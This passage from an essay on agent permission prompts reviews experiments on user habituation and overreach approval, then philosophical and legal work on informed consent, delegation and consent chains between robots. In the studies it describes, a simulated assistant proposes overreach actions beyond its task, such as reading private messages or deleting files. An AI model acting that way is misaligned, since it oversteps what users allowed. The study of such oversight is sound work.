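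The gap suggests that people push back when they consider something worth judging. It does not show that they catch dangers in plans, because a user may reject a plan to get a different design.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

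Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For comparison, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. The two groups differ, but after 50 prompts the testers may have been treating a dangerous command almost like any other.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative to manual approval, so it had a commercial reason to show that people review prompts badly. It did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect a change in which testers remained rather than a decline in anyone's attention. But the main result does not depend on any of this, and 86% is a very high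 share to approve a clearly dangerous command.

In Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 survey of software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

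About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for requests they did not expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if people notice that a request is unusual, and they become less likely to do so as they get used to seeing requests.

### How nonexperts supervised an agent for a day

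Developers have technical training that most people lack. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

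The study compared three ways of giving permission. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a language model had checked the actions in advance, so eight ran automatically and people decided on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting standing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead automatically, ask first or never proceed in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

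| | Decided every action (34 people) | Automated first check (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including setting the rules |

After adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them, the group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group deciding every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated check (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all of the necessary actions in every group.

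The rules blocked little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 cases of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

| Overreach | Approved by people who decided every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
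|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more. Those who set a rule to "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the people who still saw prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the actions that rules automatically allowed or blocked are included, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. Setting rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

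Some approvals may not have been mistakes. The study defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what each participant wanted, and many people would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight. Excluding the airport call, people who decided every action blocked about 68% of overreach. But participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a person with an "ask" rule got a prompt for a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these actions. They may have changed their minds once they saw that the insurance was only $12, or they may have just gone along with the request.

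Participants did not notice that the rules protected them less. All three groups reported a high level of control, and they did not differ reliably in how much effort they felt they had made or how well they thought they understood their decisions. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would not discover the problem.

The study has some weaknesses. A single author designed it, ran it and analysed the results. The website assigned people to the three groups at random, but the standing-rules group ended up small, so the author later recruited 19 more people for that group alone, bringing it to 35. Those 19 might differ from the other participants. In the original random sample, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than deciding every action, but only 16 people in that sample had rules. The analysis of which rules people chose and what they then approved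 was exploratory.

### Why one group blocked four times as much

People who decided every action on the simulated day blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The gap is surprising because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy.

| | Anthropic's testers | People on the simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 out of 18 |
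| Wording | A command | A plain sentence, such as "Read your private messages" |
| Length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | 18 prompts |
| Main task | Writing software | Judging the assistant's actions |
| Stakes | A test environment | An imaginary trip |

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the following explanation is inference.

Session length probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even early in their sessions, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands. But professionals may have been used to such prompts before the study started, so habituation could matter more than the change during a session suggests.

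The share of bad requests seems more important. Someone who sees questionable requests all day has a reason to keep looking for them, but after 30 harmless prompts, a tester has reason to expect another harmless one. A higher share may not always help, though. In the simulated day, people with the automated check saw seven cases of overreach among ten prompts, and they blocked slightly less of it than people who saw seven among 18. If the share matters, it may matter mainly when bad requests are very rare, as in the tool-search experiment.

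Plain language should also have helped. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but even a professional has to work out what a command does. People in the November 2026 approval experiment also blocked far more bad requests when the prompt included more information about what the agent was doing. Wording could therefore explain a large part of the gap, although the participants in that experiment, unlike Anthropic's testers, expected to judge requests.

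Participants in the simulated day also had nothing else to do. Their instructions were to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if they were supervising someone new. For the testers, each prompt interrupted a coding task. Most people's situation is closer to the testers', because they use an agent so that they can do something else.

Neither group had much to lose, so stakes don't explain the gap. But the low stakes limit how well both results apply to ordinary use. People logging in to their own bank accounts took browser warnings more seriously, so people at home may block more than the testers did. We don't know how much more, and a nonexpert at home may also see many more than 18 prompts.

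### Asking less often

The most obvious remedy is to ask fewer questions, for example only those whose answers could change the agent's plan. If two prompts in 100 are dangerous and the agent drops 80 of the harmless ones, one in ten of the remaining prompts is worth refusing, and reading them all carefully takes a fifth of the time.

The results from the simulated day are less encouraging. The automated check removed eight harmless prompts and saved about 20 seconds, but people did not block more overreach. The 11-minute session may have been too short for the benefit to appear, since people had little time to get tired of the prompts. To test this, researchers would need to follow users for weeks, as Vance and colleagues did with app warnings.

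Vance and colleagues also tested whether changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. They varied the warnings by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making them jiggle or grow as they appeared. People's attention declined less than with warnings that always looked the same, and over three weeks they continued to heed the changing warnings much more often. Changing the design helps users notice a prompt but not understand it. An agent that made every request jiggle would also waste the effect on minor requests, such as those about temporary files. It would probably be better to keep an unusual design for unusual requests, such as the first one to affect other people's files.

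### Putting the questions into one plan

An agent can also ask all its questions at once before it starts. A cleaning robot might announce in the morning that it plans to open the hall door for 20 minutes, move two chairs and wet the edge of the rug. The owner then has to pay attention only once, when she is already planning her day. That may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single requests.

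People still miss a lot in plans. Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted many faulty plans unchanged, even when the assistant had asked them nothing beforehand. The owner also needs to be able to accept or reject each item in a plan separately. Otherwise, she may let the robot open the door because she wants the chairs moved.

The agent can't plan for everything, either. It may discover halfway through a task that the folder contains other people's files, and the user's approval of the original plan doesn't cover them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since one early error can spoil all the later work. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve the plan once and for the agent to ask again only before departing from it.

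### Making standing rules decide something

Standing rules can reduce both prompts and overreach, but only if people choose "allow" or "never" instead of "ask". In the simulated day, both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had chosen it and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%.

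The participants could not have known this when they set rules for cases they had not seen, and "ask" looked like the careful choice. The other categories did mix useful actions with overreach. Setting spending to "never", for example, blocks the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Before the day began, each participant judged two examples in each category, and the two judgments differed in 66 of the 140 pairs. In 53 of those 66, the participant then chose "ask" for the category.

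Narrower rules would help, such as allowing messages to a roommate but asking about anyone new. The study's author suggests that an agent could propose such a rule after several similar approvals and let the user confirm it. The agent could also show users examples of the requests they would get, and an estimate of how many, before they choose "ask." For reversible actions, the author proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit archiving a file, but not opening a door with a cat nearby, because the cat could escape before the door is closed again.

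Developers who see permission prompts all day often end up removing them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who use Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allows some commands without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nonexperts in an 11-minute study instead left nearly every decision for later. They might also start removing prompts after a few months with an agent, but nobody has followed them for long enough to find out.

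### Predicting what the user would say

If users answer consistently, an agent could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had about 200 people imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant could share with an online tool, people could choose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

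The system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. When it predicted only where it was very confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but this covered just 25.9% of requests, so users would still have to answer the rest.

People in the test data chose to share 69% of the time, so always predicting yes would have been 69% accurate. For users with no earlier answers, the system was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than always predicting yes. When it had a user's answers about one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

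The system also wrongly predicted a yes for 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. It did worst on sensitive data that people disagree about, with an accuracy of 59.1% for payment details. Most of its errors there were refusals to share data that the person would have shared, which are safer than the reverse. But Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total. They left out people who wanted the assistant to ask again next time, who may be the hardest to predict.

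The bigger problem is that the system learns from answers that may be wrong. Wu and colleagues deliberately included some data that the assistant did not need. When participants mistakenly believed this data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little, and no participant made the appropriate choice for every item. A system that learns from these answers will repeat the mistakes and get a high accuracy score for doing so.

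Habituation makes a user's approvals less reliable as training data. A system trained on a history in which the user approved 97% of prompts could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated approval should not count as evidence of what a user wants, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Refusals are probably better evidence than approvals, because a user who clicks through prompts out of habit rarely says no. An agent could use its predictions mainly to avoid actions the user would probably refuse and to decide which requests need a more noticeable prompt. If it also skips questions when it predicts a yes, it should do so only for changes the user can easily undo. The robot would then keep asking about the open hall door even after its owner had quickly approved it 30 times, and it would still need a way to get her attention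 on the day the toddler visits.

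## When a yes counts as consent

The robot's owner has quickly approved the open door 30 times, but the robot may still not have her permission. That depends on whether her approvals count as consent, a question that philosophers and lawyers have studied most closely in medicine.

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) calls consent valid if it releases someone from a duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's valid consent lifts that duty for one operation. A cleaning robot probably has no duties of its own, but the company behind it does, including a duty not to expose a customer's cat to traffic without the customer's permission. If the customer's yes is invalid, the company still has that duty, even if the robot recorded the yes.

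### The conditions of informed consent

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists five elements that writers on informed consent largely agree on. The last column applies them to the shared folder.

| Element | What it requires | The shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person asking gives the relevant information | The agent says that 40 of the files belong to other people |
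| Understanding | The person deciding takes it in | The user knows that colleagues will lose those files |
| Voluntariness | Nobody controls the decision | The user can refuse without a threat or penalty |
| Competence | The person is able to make this kind of decision | The user can weigh lost work against free storage |
| Consent | The person gives permission | The user presses "Allow" |

Faden and Beauchamp don't accept the list as a definition. A doctor who needs an operation she performs every week can give informed consent without anyone explaining it to her, so disclosure isn't always necessary. They think the list reflects the concerns of medicine and malpractice law, which focus on what doctors have to do.

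They define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, in which the patient substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises it. Authorising is more than going along with something. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised it, and a patient who submits to a doctor's orders may not have either. People who authorise an act use their own authority to let someone else do it and accept some responsibility for the result, and they must understand that they are doing this. An owner who says "fine" to make the robot stop talking probably doesn't understand this.

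Hospitals and courts also use "informed consent" to mean permission that satisfies an institution's rules, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol understands what donating a kidney to her twin sister involves and freely agrees to do it, but her consent isn't effective because her state's age of consent for surgery is 21. Conversely, they describe a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

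A permission prompt is a consent procedure in which pressing "Allow" counts as consent. Consent is nominal when a user satisfies such a procedure without understanding what they are approving. A procedure can also reject a real authorisation, as when a user types "go on, I've checked with everyone" to an agent that accepts only the button.

Faden and Beauchamp judge consent procedures by how well they track autonomous authorisation. They see no rational way to require that a fixed share of consents, such as 80%, meet that standard. But other things being equal, one procedure is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them and accepts fewer approvals that fall short. A teach-back check would stop some nominal approvals, but if the software misread answers in ordinary language, it would also reject users who had understood.

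Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, so applying it to doors and folders goes beyond their usage. Dougherty intends his main claims to hold for consent outside medicine too.

### Why many approvals may permit nothing

If consent requires understanding, there is a short argument against relying on users' approvals:

1. A user's yes permits a side effect only if the user understands what the yes permits.
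2. Many users who approve side effects do not understand this.
3. Many approvals of side effects therefore permit nothing.

One of Dougherty's examples supports the view that consent requires understanding. A physician fails to mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile but signs the consent form because he doesn't know. His signature does not give the physician permission to operate.

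There is also evidence that users often don't understand what they are agreeing to. It includes the comprehension results from the November 2026 approval experiment and Felt and colleagues' Android survey.

However, the argument depends on how much a person has to understand. Some philosophers require only a basic description of the act. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) say that people must understand what they are authorising. Dougherty explains that, on their account, people must also know that they are consenting and how to consent or refuse. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argued that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side ought to disclose.

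On this minimal view, nearly every owner who approves the open door understands enough, because she knows what an open door is. The argument would then apply mainly to requests such as "python3 setup.py", which give a nonexpert no usable description. On a more demanding view, the person must also understand the act's purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Many more users fail to meet this requirement, but it is also more controversial. The argument fails if it uses the minimal view to justify requiring understanding and the demanding view to show that users lack it.

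Dougherty defends a middle position with the case of a refugee trapped under rubble. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would avoid that risk, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. The two share no language, so the medic uses gestures to propose moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

The refugee understands the basic act, and the medic has explained as much as possible. Dougherty still argues that the thumbs-up does not justify the move, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to decide based on what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires knowing about major risks, major benefits and the alternatives, but not about every minor side effect. For the hall door, the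 owner would need to know that a pet could get into the street and that the robot could skip the hall.

This conclusion rests on an intuition about an extreme emergency, and not everyone will share it. But there is a related reason to include major risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that people consent to an act under a particular description. An owner can agree to "leave the door open for 20 minutes" without agreeing to "give the cat 20 minutes to reach the street", although both describe the same act. O'Neill (2001) uses this kind of reason in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* to argue that consent provides only limited justification.

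In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) calls a fact that would have changed a person's decision a "deal-breaker". He retells Dougherty's example in which Courtney agrees to store a pair of antique skis for Candace. Courtney refuses to store anything that belonged to a dictator, but neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, so Candace has done nothing wrong. Taylor argues that Courtney still made her own decision, but that this kind of ignorance can undermine consent.

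A robot with no record of a cat is in a similar position to an owner who has forgotten about hers. The company may be blameless if it could not have known about the cat, but the owner still has not agreed to put the cat at risk.

### People who leave the decision to someone else

People often give permission without knowing the details, and this is usually fine. Someone who hires an accountant does not want to approve every entry. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make all decisions about treatment.

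Other people also seem willing to accept broad permission. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* describes an experiment in which people judged a woman's consent to donate her eggs to research. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated her consent 6.49 on average if she had received specific information, 5.79 if she had received broad information and 4.87 if she had received none. They considered the broad consent valid.

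But a person who delegates has to know they are delegating. An owner who says "Do whatever you need to do in the hall" knows she is leaving decisions to the robot. A user who approves deleting "old files" thinks they have decided about some abandoned drafts, and hasn't asked the agent to decide whether a colleague's contract matters.

Delegation also has limits. Dougherty imagines that Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise were a punch, Cameron could reasonably object that they did not have this in mind. Similarly, permission to do whatever the hall needs probably covers moving a chair but not losing the cat.

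People can sometimes accept a risk without knowing exactly what it is, but Dougherty argues that they need a rough idea of how likely and how serious it is. Before accepting a standing rule for a shared folder, an agent could say, "Some of these changes will be permanent, and a mistake could set your colleagues back by weeks." A user who still says "go ahead" has knowingly delegated the decision, even without seeing a list of files.

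The user should also be able to take the decision back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists usually disapprove of patients agreeing to whatever a doctor decides, but it describes a patient's request to skip the details until further notice as fairly easy to accept.

### Trust and fair dealing

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. They treat consent as communication in which a person waives certain obligations others have toward them.

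Scholars disagree about how much understanding this requires. *Advance research directives* presents their approach as separating the validity of consent from how much the patient understands, while Dougherty takes them to require that the patient understand whatever the other side must disclose. On both readings the communication has to succeed, which is unlikely when an agent shows a nonexpert a command.

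In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) object more directly to the standard of autonomous authorisation. They argue that it is unfair to researchers, who cannot tell when they may rely on someone's consent, and that it threatens reasonable limits on their responsibility for what participants understand. They would instead ask whether the two sides dealt with each other fairly. A blog post from PRIMR, an association for people who work in research ethics, explains that this model does not require comprehension, though its author is not sure that Miller and Wertheimer are right.

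Like those researchers, a robot can hear a yes but can't observe whether the person giving it understands. Dougherty accepts part of the point about fairness. If someone has received a reasonable explanation and chosen not to read it, their ignorance does not always invalidate their consent. An owner who interrupts a clear question because she wants to watch television may be the only one at fault if she misses a minor detail.

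Fairness still requires whoever asks to make some effort. Dougherty argues that how much effort is reasonable depends on the evidence about whether the other person has understood. An information sheet may be enough for most participants in a low-risk study, but a researcher has to do more for someone who says they don't understand. Similarly, once a company has seen most professional testers approve a clearly dangerous command, it can't assume showing a prompt is enough.

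In another of Dougherty's examples, a physician gives a patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. The consent is invalid because the physician caused the impairment that led to it. Habituation is similar, because an agent that shows a user 50 harmless prompts weakens the attention the user needs for the next one. The comparison is imperfect, since a bored user can decide to concentrate and a sedated patient can't, but the company still has some responsibility for approvals that result from asking too often.

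However, fair treatment does not fully replace understanding. The medic treated the refugee fairly, and Candace treated Courtney fairly. Acting fairly affects whether someone deserves blame, but they can still lack permission.

### Whether the standard is too high

Medical patients often don't understand what they agree to. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews studies of patients' comprehension and describes it as limited. If consent required full understanding, few patients could give it, and neither could most people who rent a car or install an app.

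Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than full understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the requirements depend on the situation. In its example, a busy nurse realises a patient knows very little about having blood taken. The nurse doesn't owe the patient a long explanation of the tiny risk from a clean needle, but may not use force if the patient refuses.

According to the encyclopedia, consent generally has to meet a higher standard if an intervention is riskier, has a greater effect on someone's life or involves controversial values. The standard also rises if the person asking has a conflict of interest and works without supervision. An agent therefore needs little more than a yes to move a chair, but much more to delete other people's files. Conflicts of interest can also arise with agents, because a company may benefit when users approve requests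 quickly.

Dougherty describes a dilemma for medicine. If patients must understand everything that doctors are required to tell them, malpractice is widespread. But if nothing can ensure that they do, insisting on it would prevent valuable treatment and research. Agents usually face a milder version, because a cleaning robot that cannot get valid consent can leave a hall uncleaned, whereas a hospital may have to leave someone untreated.

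### How much of the argument survives

These objections narrow the conclusion. A user's yes does not permit a side effect if they were unaware of a major risk or alternative that would have made them refuse, and did not knowingly leave the decision to the agent. Approval is valid when the change is trivial, or when the user knows that they are delegating and roughly what could go wrong.

Some nominal approvals also don't go against the user's wishes. A user may approve the deletion of 200 files without understanding that it is permanent, then find out and not mind. Dougherty holds that failing to disclose something irrelevant to the decision can still be negligent, because the agent took a chance on the user's wishes, but this differs from acting against those wishes, as happens after a mistaken approval.

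It is unclear how many approvals are invalid by this standard. In the experiments with agents, researchers counted approvals of actions they had defined as unsafe or outside the task, and most did not ask participants which risks would have changed their minds. Invalid approvals are probably common when the question is about commands or shared data, because nonexperts often can't work out the consequences, and less common when it is about carpets or chairs.

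A refusal requires less understanding than consent does. Dougherty gives the example of someone too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medicine. Medical staff might be allowed to give it if the person asks for it, but not to force it on them if they refuse. An agent should likewise accept a no from a user who has misunderstood the question, though it may explain the mistake once.

### Consent around robots

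Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, apply legal ideas about consent to human-robot interaction. They draw mainly on the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate acts that wrong another person, such as unwanted touching and trespass. They distinguish several forms of consent:

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A diner tells a waiter to take the plate |
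| Apparent | The person is not willing, but someone reasonably thinks they are | A nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who secretly dislikes being touched |
| Presumed | The person has not consented but would if asked | A passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car |
| Constructive | The law allows the act even if the person objects | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |
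| Reluctant | The person goes along unhappily | A taxi passenger stays silent on a route that brings back a trauma |

Actual consent is a state of mind, and words or gestures are only evidence of it. An owner's automatic yes may therefore be merely apparent consent, which a robot can rely on only while it has good reason to think she is willing. If she regularly answers before the robot finishes its question, it has less reason to think so. Apparent consent can excuse the nurse, but Sarathy and colleagues say that without actual consent the act remains morally wrong.

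Consent can change what an act is. Sarathy and colleagues quote the legal scholar Heidi Hurd, who wrote that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. If a care robot takes hold of someone's arm, it may be helping them stand up or restraining them, and which it is may depend on whether they agreed.

The setting also determines what someone has agreed to. In another of their examples, a head waiter steps close to a guest and says "May I?", and the guest holds out his arms so that the waiter can take his coat. The gesture does not give the waiter permission to search him, although the same gesture might permit a search at an airport. A robot that matched gestures to permissions without considering the setting would misjudge what the guest had agreed to.

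Presumed consent is useful in an emergency. If a toddler is running toward the street, a robot should shut the door without asking. Outside emergencies, Sarathy and colleagues limit presumed consent to minor, customary contact, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. A manufacturer could not use it to justify a robot leaving a door open every day when it could easily ask.

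Consent can also be conditional, and people can withdraw it. If the owner says "yes, once the cat is in the bedroom", the robot has no permission until the cat is there. Sarathy and colleagues base their analysis on legal doctrine and short invented cases rather than experiments, and they call on researchers to develop ways of measuring consent. Their categories help designers see what a yes might mean, but they don't show how often people expect a robot to ask.

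### People who have not agreed

A robot can affect people other than the person who gives it a task. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a robot vacuum cleaner can get in a visitor's way, overhear private conversations and record video while it maps a home. They therefore prefer the term "interactants" to "users".

The owner can waive only her own protections. She can accept the risk to her carpet, but she can't waive her housemate's privacy, and a user can't give away a colleague's interest in a contract just because both have access to the folder. Even a fully informed yes from the user isn't enough when other people's interests are at stake. The agent has to ask those people, avoid the change or rely on an arrangement they have already accepted, such as a workplace rule about who may delete shared files.

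People with dementia may live with a robot that someone else set up. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) cites research indicating that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task at a particular time. By that definition, a person with dementia might be able to decide whether a robot may bring her tea, but not whether it may send video to her daughter, and she might manage the harder decision in the morning but not in the evening.

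If the user cannot decide for herself, her earlier instructions or the decision of a person authorised to act for her may take the place of her consent. Her refusals should still count. If she pushes away a robot that is trying to lift her arm, it should stop unless there is an emergency, even if her daughter approved the exercise.

Workers may understand the form they sign when they agree to work alongside robots, but not the implications, such as what the robots will record or how their own jobs will change. Haklidir cites an ethical framework for manufacturing that calls this the "illusion of informed consent". Workers may also feel that they can't refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when patients join their own doctor's study because they fear worse care if they decline, people often treat their consent as involuntary even if the doctor never made a threat. An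 employee whose manager asks for a signature may have a similar fear, which a clearer form would not remove.

### Permission passed between robots

Haklidir mainly examines what happens to consent when one robot passes a task to another. In his domestic scenario, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot hands the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to throw away expired items. Each step seems reasonable, but the resident never agreed to have anything thrown away.

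Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask again:

score = α × irreversibility + β × time since consent + γ × length of the chain + λ × vagueness

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the four weights add up to 1. In the worked example, a patient has agreed to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give medicine. Irreversibility is rated 0.6 and has a weight of 0.4, so it adds 0.24 to the score. The other three factors each have a weight of 0.2 and add 0.075 for time, 0.12 for the length of the chain and 0.06 for vagueness. The total of 0.495 is above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the system goes ahead without asking again.

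This is a proposal, supported by three invented scenarios and illustrative numbers. Haklidir has not built the system or tested it on people, and says the weights and threshold need empirical work. These values matter because, with a threshold of 0.5, the medicine's score alone would no longer trigger a new question.

The score also depends on how the system describes an action. Haklidir lists opening a door as fully reversible, but closing the door doesn't bring back a cat that has run out. Actions he classes as irreversible require fresh consent whatever their score, so whether a robot asks before opening the door would depend on whether its designers had considered pets.

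The proposed record of consent seems useful even without the score. It stores who agreed, to which actions, where, for how long and with what exceptions. It also states whether one robot may pass the permission to another; by default it may not. A record like this would keep "yes, for 20 minutes, with the cat in the bedroom" from being reduced to "door: allowed".

### Blame and false evidence

Nominal consent can make the user look responsible for a decision they never really made. If a colleague's contract disappears, the company can point to a log showing that the user pressed "Allow" at 2:14 p.m.

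The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. Elish studied accidents, not permission prompts, but a user who has to judge an unexpected request in a few seconds is in a comparable position.

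Faden and Beauchamp argue that people who authorise an act take on some responsibility for it, but only if they understand that they are authorising it, and whoever they authorise must still carry it out without negligence. Dougherty adds that responsibility depends on what happened before the choice. If officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian walks through the site, it matters whether the officials had a good reason to dig, limited the danger and warned people. Recording the user's approval is therefore not enough. An approval log should also show what the agent told the user, what it left out and how many prompts it had shown that day.

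The approval may also mislead the agent about what the user wants. Sarathy and colleagues argue that designers should not equate consent with a user's preferences. The taxi passenger accepts a route that she dislikes. Most people prefer a robot not to approach from behind, but would want it to push them out of the way of a car.

An automatic yes may reveal almost nothing about consent or preference. Suppose an owner would object to the open door on 5% of days if she thought about it, and she says yes on 99% of the other days. On days when she would object, she says yes 10% of the time if she pays attention and 90% of the time if she answers automatically. An attentive yes then lowers the chance of an objection from 5% to about 0.5%, while an automatic yes lowers it only to about 4.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that a robot could collect hundreds of automatic answers and still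 not know whether she minds today.

### The data-protection standard

If a robot records video of a home or an agent reads someone's messages, data-protection law may apply. Haklidir summarises the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. The regulation also allows some uses of personal data without consent, such as to protect someone's life. Its consent rules apply to data processing, not physical actions, so they may cover a robot recording the hall but not leaving the door open.

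### Three approvals of the open door

Suppose the robot asks, "May I leave the hall door open for 20 minutes? It leads to the street, and I won't be able to see who goes through." Three owners say yes.

The first shuts her cat in the bedroom before she answers. She knows the main risk, could have asked the robot to skip the hall, and has decided freely. Her consent is informed, and it covers 20 minutes with the cat shut away. The robot needs to ask again if it is still working an hour later or if somebody has let the cat out.

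The second says, "You decide, I trust you." She has heard that the door leads to the street and that the robot can't watch it, so she can validly leave the decision to the robot without thinking through every consequence. But suppose she once saw an advertisement for a model that senses an approaching cat and closes the door, and she believes this robot will do the same. If she would have refused without that belief, she is mistaken about a deal-breaker, and her yes does not permit the risk. The robot can make such mistakes less likely by adding, "I can't detect pets."

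The third says yes before the robot reaches the word "street". Her answer today is nominal consent, but the robot may still have permission. If she understood the question on the first day and meant her answer to apply to every cleaning, that answer is still valid, and the 30 automatic ones since then have added nothing to it. The robot could ask her to confirm it as a standing rule and then ask again only when the circumstances change. If she never understood the question, none of her answers was informed consent.

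When a friend visits with a toddler, none of these answers is enough. The first owner has dealt only with the cat, the second trusted the robot with her own household, and the third may have decided when no children were there. The robot should keep the door shut until the owner has considered the toddler and the toddler's parent knows about the door.
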